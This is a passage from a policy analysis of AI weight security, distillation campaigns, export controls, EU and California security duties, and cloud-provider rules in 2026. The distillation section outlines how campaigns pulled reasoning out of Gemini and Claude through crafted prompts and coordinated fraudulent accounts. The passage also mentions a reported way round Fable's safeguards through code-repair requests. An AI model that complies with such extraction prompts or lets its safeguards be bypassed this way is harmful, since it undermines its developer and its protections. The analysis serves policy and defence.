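The distiller then collects answers by choosing a skill, writing prompts that exercise it, and using software to send thousands of variations. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Such requests look harmless individually but look suspicious when tens of thousands arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

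Answers that include the reasoning are especially valuable to distillers, because a student model can learn from the intermediate steps as well as the result. Google usually shows users only a summary of its model's reasoning, so distillers try to extract the rest. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that instructed Gemini to keep its "thinking content" in the user's language, apparently to reproduce its reasoning in languages other than English. Google said it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the full reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek instead asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This reconstruction might be good training material even if it differs from the original reasoning.

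The distiller then trains the student. In the simplest method, the training software adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answer to a prompt more likely. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers and the training favours those that score well. The teacher can supply the tasks or the scores. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using Claude to score answers against a written list of criteria. A score may be a single number, so a distiller using this method could learn a good deal from a small volume of text.

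### What a student model learns

The student learns to answer the kinds of question in the collection more as the teacher would. The distiller does not obtain the teacher's weights, or the code and data that produced them, and still needs chips and a reasonably capable model to start from. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, whereas developers use trillions in the first stage of training a large model. Exchanges about programming can be much longer, but even at ten times the length the total would be only 160 billion. Distillation on this scale could improve a model that already had most of its general knowledge, but it could not replace the earlier training.

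The student may do badly on tasks that the distiller did not sample. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, acknowledged this limit in an April memorandum. He said that distilled models do not replicate the originals' full capabilities but can appear to perform comparably on selected benchmarks. High test scores are therefore weak evidence that a student matches its teacher. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours sanctions, concedes that outsiders struggle to measure how much a campaign improves a model, and that the gain probably depends on the skill targeted and the distiller's own competence.

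Distillation transfers safeguards poorly. The student model will learn the teacher's refusals only if the distiller collects examples of them and trains on them. A company gathering solutions to programming problems has little reason to do that. It can still add its own safeguards, so a distilled model need not be unprotected.

### The campaigns disclosed in February 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memorandum to the House of Representatives committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The News reported that OpenAI said accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that disguised where the requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written software to collect outputs for distillation.

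Google reported the same day that it had identified more than 100,000 prompts in the campaign against Gemini's reasoning. It attributed distillation attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, without naming any, so the problem it described was broader than a contest between the United States and China. Google also said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the state hacking groups it tracked in 2025.

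On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company accused | Exchanges alleged | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, scoring of answers, ways to steer conversations away from censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
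| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming and tool use |

DeepSeek is the most famous of the three but accounts for only about one per cent of the total. The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in ordinary use, so a cap on each account would have inconvenienced honest customers as well. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

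### Washington's response and the companies' replies

In his memorandum of 23 April, Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns, as quoted in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). The Next Web describes the memorandum as a non-binding policy statement. It told federal departments to share intelligence with developers, help them strengthen their defences and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but announced no sanctions. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Whether distillation is also a crime remains unsettled.

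In July the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. In early September US law enforcement and intelligence officials issued a statement accusing Chinese companies of using distillation to copy American laboratories' intellectual property, according to *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026).

Much less is on record from the accused companies. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memorandum in February. DeepSeek had answered an older charge in 2025, when the journal Nature was reviewing its paper on the reasoning model R1. It denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but accepted that R1's underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which would contain AI-written text. Fudan University, in Shanghai, published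 a broader objection to the April memorandum, calling it part of a new round of technology controls and attributing it to American unease about Chinese progress. That objection concerns the memorandum's motive and does not settle whether the campaigns took place.

### How far the evidence goes

Anthropic says it identified the three companies "with high confidence" from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It also says it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. This is the right kind of evidence, but Anthropic's post only describes it, so readers have to trust the company's attribution. OpenAI's separate complaint about DeepSeek lends that attribution some support.

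These developers also have commercial reasons to make the accusation. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called Google's report a "self-assessment" that cast the company as both victim and hero. Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that companies selling closed models could benefit from greater scrutiny of open-weight ones, and it treats the government's allegations as not yet substantiated. Official statements would corroborate the accusation better if they relied on intelligence that did not come from the developers.

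The case is weakest on whether collecting answers led to better models. Anthropic claims that Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but it gives no measurement. Researchers could test how plausible this is by training one of two copies of an open-weight model on a similar collection of answers and comparing the results. The experiment would show what distillation can achieve, but not what MiniMax or Moonshot gained from it. On the present evidence, it is reasonable to believe that somebody collected Claude's outputs on a very large scale, but it is too early to say how much of Chinese progress this explains.

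### Know-how compared with weights

Stolen know-how mainly helps organisations that can already train large models, but to them it may be worth more than stolen weights. A company that uses stolen methods to train its own model ends up with different weights, so it can sell the model openly with less risk that the original developer will recognise it. Distillation also produces different weights, but the distiller has to keep querying the original model and can lose access at any time.

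Weights are also much easier to define than know-how. They are a particular set of numbers, and an investigator who has two files can compare them. Know-how includes secret algorithms, but also an engineer's sense of which experiment to try next, which may combine one employer's secrets with published research and ten years of practice. A legal definition broad enough to cover all of this would also cover much ordinary professional skill, while one limited to documents would miss what people remember.

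Knowledge of the training methods is difficult to guard because researchers have to share it to do their jobs. Limiting it to a few dozen people, as some of RAND's experts wanted to do with access to weights, would leave most of a laboratory's researchers unable to work on the model. Contractors also need some of it.

A developer also cannot easily trace know-how once it has leaked. If a competitor's model suddenly improves, the competitor may have stolen a method, hired someone who knew it, read a paper or worked it out independently. A developer can watermark a copy of its weights but has no equivalent for an idea. Distillation leaves records on the servers that host the teacher model, but the student model itself may be weak evidence, because the web now contains so much AI-written text that a model can pick up ChatGPT's phrasing even if its developer never prompted ChatGPT.

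### Job mobility, open science and public outputs

Most ways that know-how spreads are lawful and useful. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, though it still protects trade secrets. Stricter rules might keep more know-how inside each company, but they would tie researchers to employers whose conduct they objected to and make it harder to start new companies.

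Publication lets other researchers check a developer's claims, and it spreads safety methods along with other know-how. For example, the public is better off if every developer knows of the finding that removing harmful material from training data makes a model harder to misuse. A general policy of secrecy would hold back such results unless it exempted them, and a single paper may well contain both a safety method and a way to make models more capable.

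Learning from a model's outputs is harder to judge. American laboratories trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, as Just Security acknowledges, so it is awkward for them to object when others learn from their models' outputs. A programmer who reads Claude's explanation of an error and writes better code afterwards has taken nothing from Anthropic. The alleged campaigns involved fraudulent accounts, disguised origins and enormous scale, and those features are a better basis for a rule than the use of outputs alone. Kratsios made a similar distinction in July. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), he praised legitimate distillation for producing smaller, more efficient models and condemned the "large-scale, covert" kind.

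The line will still be hard to enforce without affecting other people. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups because fraudsters exploited these most often. Advocates of open models fear that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions even on independently built models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", since researchers can modify and study open-weight models far more freely than closed ones.

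## Controls on the most capable models: export rules, required security and release limits

Model weights are easier to regulate than know-how. Governments have tried export licences, security duties and limits on who may use the finished model. The United States wrote an export licence requirement that it never enforced, and in June 2026 it restricted two of Anthropic's models for 18 days. The European Union and California have relied mainly on security duties.

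### An export licence that nobody had to apply for

Under American export law, a company needs a licence to send listed goods, software and technology to certain places. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, sorts the listed items into numbered categories. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added a category for model weights, ECCN 4E091, as part of a larger rule on AI chips known as the AI Diffusion Rule.

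The category covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication), according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 30,000 chips would need a little over three months to reach that total, so only a few companies could have trained such a model.

The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* explains that the licence requirement applied worldwide, and that BIS would normally refuse applications for countries outside a short list of allies. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad in a facility built around American chips.

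The rule exempted published weights. BIS described the control as covering "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", and American export rules generally do not apply to technology that anyone may freely obtain and share. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, presumably because an adversary could have downloaded that better model without a licence.

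Whoever wanted to send the weights abroad had to apply for a licence. For example, Anthropic would have needed permission to place a copy of a sufficiently large Claude model in a data centre in Brazil. The requirement could do little to prevent theft directly, because a hacker would not have applied. It might have kept copies out of badly protected places, and it would have given prosecutors another charge against a person who knowingly sent a copy abroad.

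No company ever had to comply with the rule. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, it took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to meet its requirements. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce it.

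The press release did not amend the regulation, however, and the text remained in place for another 18 months. The National Law Review pointed out in July 2026 that Commerce could have revived the control on weights without notice. It also reported GAO's finding that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* mistakenly described the regulation as already rescinded.

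BIS removed the category in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the same rule deleted the provision on weights trained abroad. The rule controls chips and the computing power that data centres rent to Chinese companies, but it puts no general licence requirement on weights.

### What still governs a transfer of weights

Export law can still apply to weights after the category's removal, because the regulations also cover technology and software that appear in no specific category. An exporter can send such items to most destinations without a licence, but not to embargoed countries, to organisations on the government's restricted lists, or to anyone who the exporter knows will use them for certain weapons or for military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that giving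 someone access to the weights probably counts as releasing technology, because the weights are the technology.

An American developer can therefore probably move a closed model to its own data centre in Japan without seeking permission, but it could not lawfully give the model to a Chinese military intelligence unit. The rules leave a large gap between these cases, since a transfer to an ordinary private company in Shanghai would apparently need no licence unless the weights fell into another controlled category or the developer had reason to suspect a forbidden use. Few developers would want to make such a transfer, because the weights are their most valuable asset, so self-interest currently discourages many of the transfers that 4E091 was meant to control.

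Some chip rules also affect weights indirectly. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. According to the National Law Review, one condition is that cloud companies receiving the chips commit not to transfer model weights trained on them. BIS can also tell a single company by private letter that it now needs a licence for a particular item, whether or not the item meets a computing threshold. Commerce used this power against Anthropic in June.

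### Duties to protect the weights

The EU's AI Act addresses leaks more directly. Article 55(1)(d) requires the provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's preamble lists accidental leakage, unauthorised release and theft among the dangers to consider, and it mentions protecting algorithms as well as weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets different requirements.

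| | EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | More than 10²⁶ training operations |
| Who must act | Companies that offer the model in the EU | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Duty | Adequate protection for the model and its infrastructure | Publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, the security of unreleased weights |
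| In force since | August 2025 | January 2026 |

The EU's Code of Practice makes the vague term "adequate" more specific. The Code is voluntary, so a company may show that it complies with the Act in another way, and Meta declined to sign. Signatories set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to withstand, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. They then adopt measures to meet that goal, including encryption, restricted access and a register of every place that holds the weights. This is close to the aim of RAND's SL3. Signatories decide which other attackers to expect, so the Code does not clearly require them to withstand a leading intelligence agency.

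The Code also exempts a model from these security measures if it is less capable than one whose weights are already available for download. The reasoning is sensible and resembles that of the American export rule, but models are hard to compare when one has an unusual strength. A closed model might be worse than an open one at most things and still be better at designing proteins.

SB 53 requires a developer to say in its framework how it protects its unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders, but sets no minimum standard of security. A developer that does not do what it has said breaks the law. This makes promises like those Habryka and Anthropic's staff argued over legally binding, but it also gives cautious developers a reason to promise less. Developers may redact details that would help an attacker, which is reasonable but means outsiders have to take much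 of the framework on trust. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

Both the EU and California place the security duty on the developer, the company best able to carry it out, and not, at least directly, on the cloud company whose staff maintain the machines. Neither requires the most demanding measures, such as isolated storage or a strict limit on outgoing data. Their rules are more likely to bring a careless developer up to the standard of its competitors than to make any developer safe from a determined government.

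### The restriction of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable was for general customers and had stronger safeguards, while Mythos was less restricted and intended for selected organisations. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees.

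According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The restriction applied to foreigners, but the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody.

The government has not published the evidence behind the order. Anthropic said that officials had told it only verbally about a possible way round Fable's safeguards, which was to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but its account was specific, and Commerce published nothing to contradict it.

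Commerce relied on a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a defined group of countries, such as Russia and Venezuela, and on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The order applied to foreigners of every nationality, so even a Canadian accountant lost access. The Harvard Law Review essay found the military-intelligence regulation an odd choice for an order that broad, and also because the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

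### Whether using a model is an export

A deeper legal problem was that export rules cover the sending of an item, or the "release" of technology to a foreign person, and a customer who types a question into Fable never receives the weights, the architecture or the code. BIS had said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. It had also long advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* argued that Congress and BIS had designed these powers for separate transfers of an identifiable item, and that they are a poor fit for a model anyone can query at any time.

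Commerce might answer that distillation makes access equivalent to release. The Harvard Law Review essay offers a good counterexample. With much effort, programmers can sometimes reconstruct readable source code from the compiled program a customer receives, yet the regulations exclude compiled code from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer is probably not a release merely because it could be used for distillation. The company Legion Legaltech raised similar objections in a lawsuit it filed on 23 June.

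The legal case for the letter was strongest where it covered sending the models themselves abroad. For 18 days, the weights of Fable and Mythos needed an export licence, regardless of how much computing had been used to train them. But Anthropic apparently had no wish to give its weights to outsiders. In practice, the order affected customers, who had never had the weights. If a foreign agency had already stolen a copy, it could have kept using Mythos while Anthropic's own customers could not.

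### How the restriction ended

In a letter of 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Commerce whether it had followed the Act's interagency and public-notice process for emerging technologies, whether other models had the same capability, and what would persuade it to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

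On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos, according to a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos remained limited to a select group of American organisations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that Anthropic had added a filter against the disputed technique, which also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

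In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme, though after Fable it was hard to regard it as entirely voluntary. Under the scheme, developers could offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

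Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, called the result a licensing regime that the government denied it was running, with rules that officials seemed to make up as they went along. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, saw a worse danger in that a developer that finds an alarming ability in its next model may hesitate to tell the government if it expects a sudden ban. The government would then lose its best source of early warning and time to prepare defences.

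The episode also made open-weight models more attractive. Kahn reported that more companies were considering them as a fallback, because no government can switch off a model that a customer already has a copy of. The most capable of these models were Chinese. The measure was meant to keep foreigners from getting a dangerous ability, but it may have led customers to models over which the US government has much less control.

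Limiting access can still be useful. Companies with early access to the first Mythos model used it to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins think that a few weeks' lead may have been enough. A staged release works if the weights stay secure and the government settles its criteria beforehand, which it had not done when it issued the June order.

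### The dispute over open weights

In July the debate turned to models that anyone can download. On 16 July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The National Law Review described it as the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard. Reports then suggested that some American officials wanted to stop US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed a letter in support of open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business.

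Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a statement in late July. He said that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals or foreign armies, because the ban would restrict only legitimate American businesses.

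He proposed three other measures. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against smuggling. It should also crack down on industrial-scale distillation. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release, with an exemption for less capable models such as those from universities and start-ups.

Amodei agreed with much of the industry letter, including its claims that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence could take years even in the best case. The balance may be different for software, because a company can sometimes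 repair a flaw in days. Because the balance may differ between capabilities, there is a fair argument for testing them separately.

His reply is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted a ban. He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had "never been my goal". The broader suspicion of self-interest is harder to dismiss, because the measures he does support would also help Anthropic. Chip controls and action on distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors. Mandatory testing could favour closed models like Anthropic's, because they can pass with the help of safeguards that the developer keeps in place, while an honest test of an open model has to assume that somebody will remove them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that the bar for open models may therefore be "prohibitively high".

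This unequal effect does not make the tests unfair, since the difference in risk is real. But somebody other than Anthropic or its competitors should decide what counts as a pass, because these companies have a commercial interest in the result. That interest does not make Anthropic's argument wrong, and Anthropic would have to submit its own models to the same tests.

Jurisdiction is a harder problem, because an American law could make Meta test a model before publishing it but could not stop Moonshot from publishing one in Beijing. The United States could forbid its own companies to use an untested Chinese model, but Amodei says this would not stop bad actors. He recognises that testing would have to be global and would need China's agreement, and he thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible.

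### Chips and files as objects of control

Amodei's proposals put chips first, based on a common argument that governments can control chips but not files. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and two laboratories cannot use the same capacity at once. Chips also need shipping, housing and electricity. A file has none of these limits, and each extra copy costs almost nothing.

The record of chip controls is more mixed. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China in violation of export rules. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the company also rented computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, who could use the chips without moving them. BIS restricted such rentals only in November 2026. Amodei himself wrote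 of "rampant smuggling". Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* (2025) points out that DeepSeek built its R1 model despite the ban on selling China the best chips.

American policy has also been inconsistent. According to the National Law Review, Washington imposed a licence requirement on one Nvidia chip in April 2025 and reversed its position in July. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, complained in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that Canadians could not use Fable while loopholes let chips reach China. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that chips, like open weights, may be impossible to get back once they have left the country.

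This makes the difference between chips and files one of degree, but doesn't remove it. A smuggler who diverts 1,000 chips has to divert more to supply more. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, a slow response that could still prevent later shipments. No equivalent step is possible once weights are on a public torrent. Stopping half the chip trade still leaves the buyer with only about half the computing power, but blocking 99 of 100 copies of a file fails if the remaining copy is public.

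Training a model at the old export threshold would take 30,000 chips for a few months, but about ten chips could hold a stolen one-terabyte model in memory. Chip controls can slow a country that wants to train its own frontier model or run a stolen one for millions of people. They do very little against a small group that wants to ask a stolen model a few thousand questions, because nobody can police chips closely enough to keep ten out of reach. The case for chip controls is therefore strongest for Amodei's first worry, a rival state with better AI than the United States, and weakest for a leaked model in the hands of criminals.

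### Why thresholds miss smaller models

Most of these rules must define which models they cover. The number of operations used in training is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and because a threshold based on it exempts nearly everyone who is not working at the frontier. But a model's danger depends on what it can do, and the number of operations measures only how much computation went into training it. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told Reason in 2025 that a lot of training does not in itself make a model intelligent or risky.

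Training compute becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, or fallen nearly threefold a year. If a dangerous ability first appeared in a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and the computing needed fell threefold a year, a developer could reach the same ability with 10²⁶ operations a year later, and California's law would no longer cover the model. After a little over three years, the computing needed would fall below the EU's presumption threshold of 10²⁵. The ability would be just as dangerous, and many more organisations could afford to build a model that had it.

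Distillation widens the gap between a model's training compute and its abilities, because the student's total would ordinarily leave out the compute used to train its teacher. Users can also make a small model more capable by giving it better tools or letting it reason for longer, neither of which adds to its training compute. Lowering the threshold every year would cover more of these models, but it would also cover harmless models from universities and small companies. The European Commission can adjust the EU threshold and can designate a model that falls below it, which helps if officials learn what the model can do in time.

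The alternative is to regulate models by ability, which requires tests whose results are often disputable. Kahn described claims that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, had equalled Mythos in cybersecurity. It seemed able to find many of the same flaws, but there was no sign that it could chain them into a working attack, as Mythos could. A regulator who tested only the ability to find flaws would have put the two models in the same class.

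The weakness of a threshold that follows the frontier is that it could lift security requirements too soon. US government evaluators judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model about six months older, according to the National Law Review. If open-weight models stay that close, a closed model could qualify for the EU Code's exemption within a year or so of its launch, and its developer could then drop the Code's security measures. A thief would have little reason to take that model by then, but its successors would probably use much of the same code, storage and staff, which would still need protecting.

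## Duties for cloud providers

A cloud provider rents out computing power or storage in its data centres. Many developers keep their model weights on a provider's machines, so the provider's guards, staff and software help protect them. Anyone who gets hold of a copy also needs chips to run it, and renting them from a cloud provider for a few weeks is much cheaper than buying them.

American law has so far dealt mostly with Chinese companies renting chips abroad that export rules prevent them from buying, rather than with stolen models. The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, governs rentals of many hundreds of chips, but a stolen model could run on 16.

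### Securing, recording, verifying and enforcing

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible duties of cloud companies into four roles. As a securer, a provider protects the weights and other data that customers keep on its machines. As a record keeper, it stores information about who used how much computing power. As a verifier, it checks a customer's identity or what a computing job involves. As an enforcer, it cuts off a customer who breaks the rules. Reporting to the government is a separate matter in this scheme, since a company can keep records for years and hand them over only when the law requires it.

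Of these roles, only securing helps to stop weights from leaving a developer's control. The others become useful once a copy is out. Investigators could learn from records who rented the machines it ran on, verification might reveal the copy while it was running, and enforcement would mean switching it off.

A duty concerning stolen weights would be new mainly in its subject, because governments already give private companies similar duties. Heim and colleagues mention airlines, which verify passengers' identities and deny some of them boarding, and banks, which keep records and act against illicit transfers. Cloud companies themselves have to report child abuse images and follow privacy law when they handle data.

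It would also be harder to carry out, because a provider can see much less of a computing job than an airline can see of a passenger. At a minimum, it has billing information and basic technical data on how a customer uses the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to estimate how much computing a job has consumed and to tell training from inference. Training keeps a large group of chips busy for weeks and makes them exchange data constantly, while the load on a chatbot rises and falls with the number of people using it. Without access to the customer's code and data, a provider cannot tell which data a model was trained on, whether it passed a particular test, or whether it was stolen. The provider could see that a customer was running some model, but thousands of legitimate businesses do the same.

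The scheme in *Governing Through the Cloud* was also aimed at much bigger customers than most thieves would be. It would cover workloads costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which would spare ordinary customers and keep the number of companies under scrutiny small. That is sensible for overseeing frontier model development, but someone who has stolen a finished model does not need to spend that much.

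### The know-your-customer proposal of 2024

A know-your-customer duty requires a company to establish who its customers are and, in some versions, who owns them and what they do with the service. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed such a duty for American cloud companies. The companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking.

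The identity checks originated in an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, after foreign hackers had used rented American servers. The reports on training came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Of the four roles, the proposal mostly covered record keeping, with some verification. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to also cover domestic customers who used computing at the scale of frontier models, because dangerous development could happen in the United States too.

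The proposal was better suited to leaks than later American rules because its identity checks did not depend on how much computing a customer rented. A foreigner who wanted 16 chips would have had to give a name and address, which investigators could have used later. The checks would not have revealed what the customer was running, and a criminal could have used a front company or someone else's identity documents. The proposal would not have covered an American thief, although providers would have had to ask all their customers for some information to find out which ones were foreign.

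Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and no final version of the proposal appears to have followed. Customer checks returned a year later as a condition of selling chips. The January 2026 BIS policy on certain chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires recipients to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. BIS can enforce this condition by refusing later shipments, even when the data centre is in a country where it has no inspectors.

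### A bill that stalled and a rule that went ahead

Export controls traditionally cover things that leave a country. A company in Shanghai that rents a chip in Malaysia receives only the results of the chip's calculations, not the chip or its design. The Remote Access Security Act would have given the US government explicit power to restrict such remote access by foreign adversaries.

The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it had still not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale. Li was therefore premature in writing, in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, that American controls on AI computing were no longer limited by geography. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

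BIS's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November, while companies still had 60 days to comment on it. The same rule removed the export control on model weights. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

There was evidence that Chinese companies were getting around American export controls through other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly among importers of American AI chips after Washington tightened its controls on China. Some of those chips were probably smuggled onwards, but Chinese companies could apparently rent the rest legally in the countries that had imported them.

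BIS justified the rule by citing dangers including faster development of weapons of mass destruction, sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and shifts in the military balance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A stolen model could contribute to any of these. But the rule is meant to keep Chinese and other restricted companies from using large numbers of chips to train advanced models, and it does not distinguish a company's own model from a stolen one.

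### Who needs a licence

The main part of the rule covers advanced AI chips, and servers containing them, sent to data centres outside the United States. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is based in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore restricted. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

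The licence requirement continues after the chips are sold. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer within the country, even if the chips stay in the same building with the same owner. An operator that lawfully bought its chips two years ago may therefore need a licence before it takes on a large Chinese customer. WilmerHale notes that the rule makes no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. The rule does exempt computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products on a shopping site, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

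Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) calculates that operators already serving restricted companies must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue serving them, and warns that an application alone is not enough. The duty applies to operators that provide a "significant volume" of computing power, a term the rule does not define.

The rules are stricter for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments of advanced chips to these countries need a licence regardless of how the recipient will use them, unless the recipient belongs to a group headquartered in the United States. The supplier then has to send BIS monthly reports. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), BIS saw an "unacceptable risk of diversion" in these countries.

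The text of the new control does not cover data centres inside the United States, the National Law Review explains, because chips installed there have never been exported. A company could therefore need a licence to sell a service from Malaysia but not to sell the same service from Virginia. This is an odd result for a rule about access to computing power, but it follows because the rule is based on chip exports.

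### The threshold

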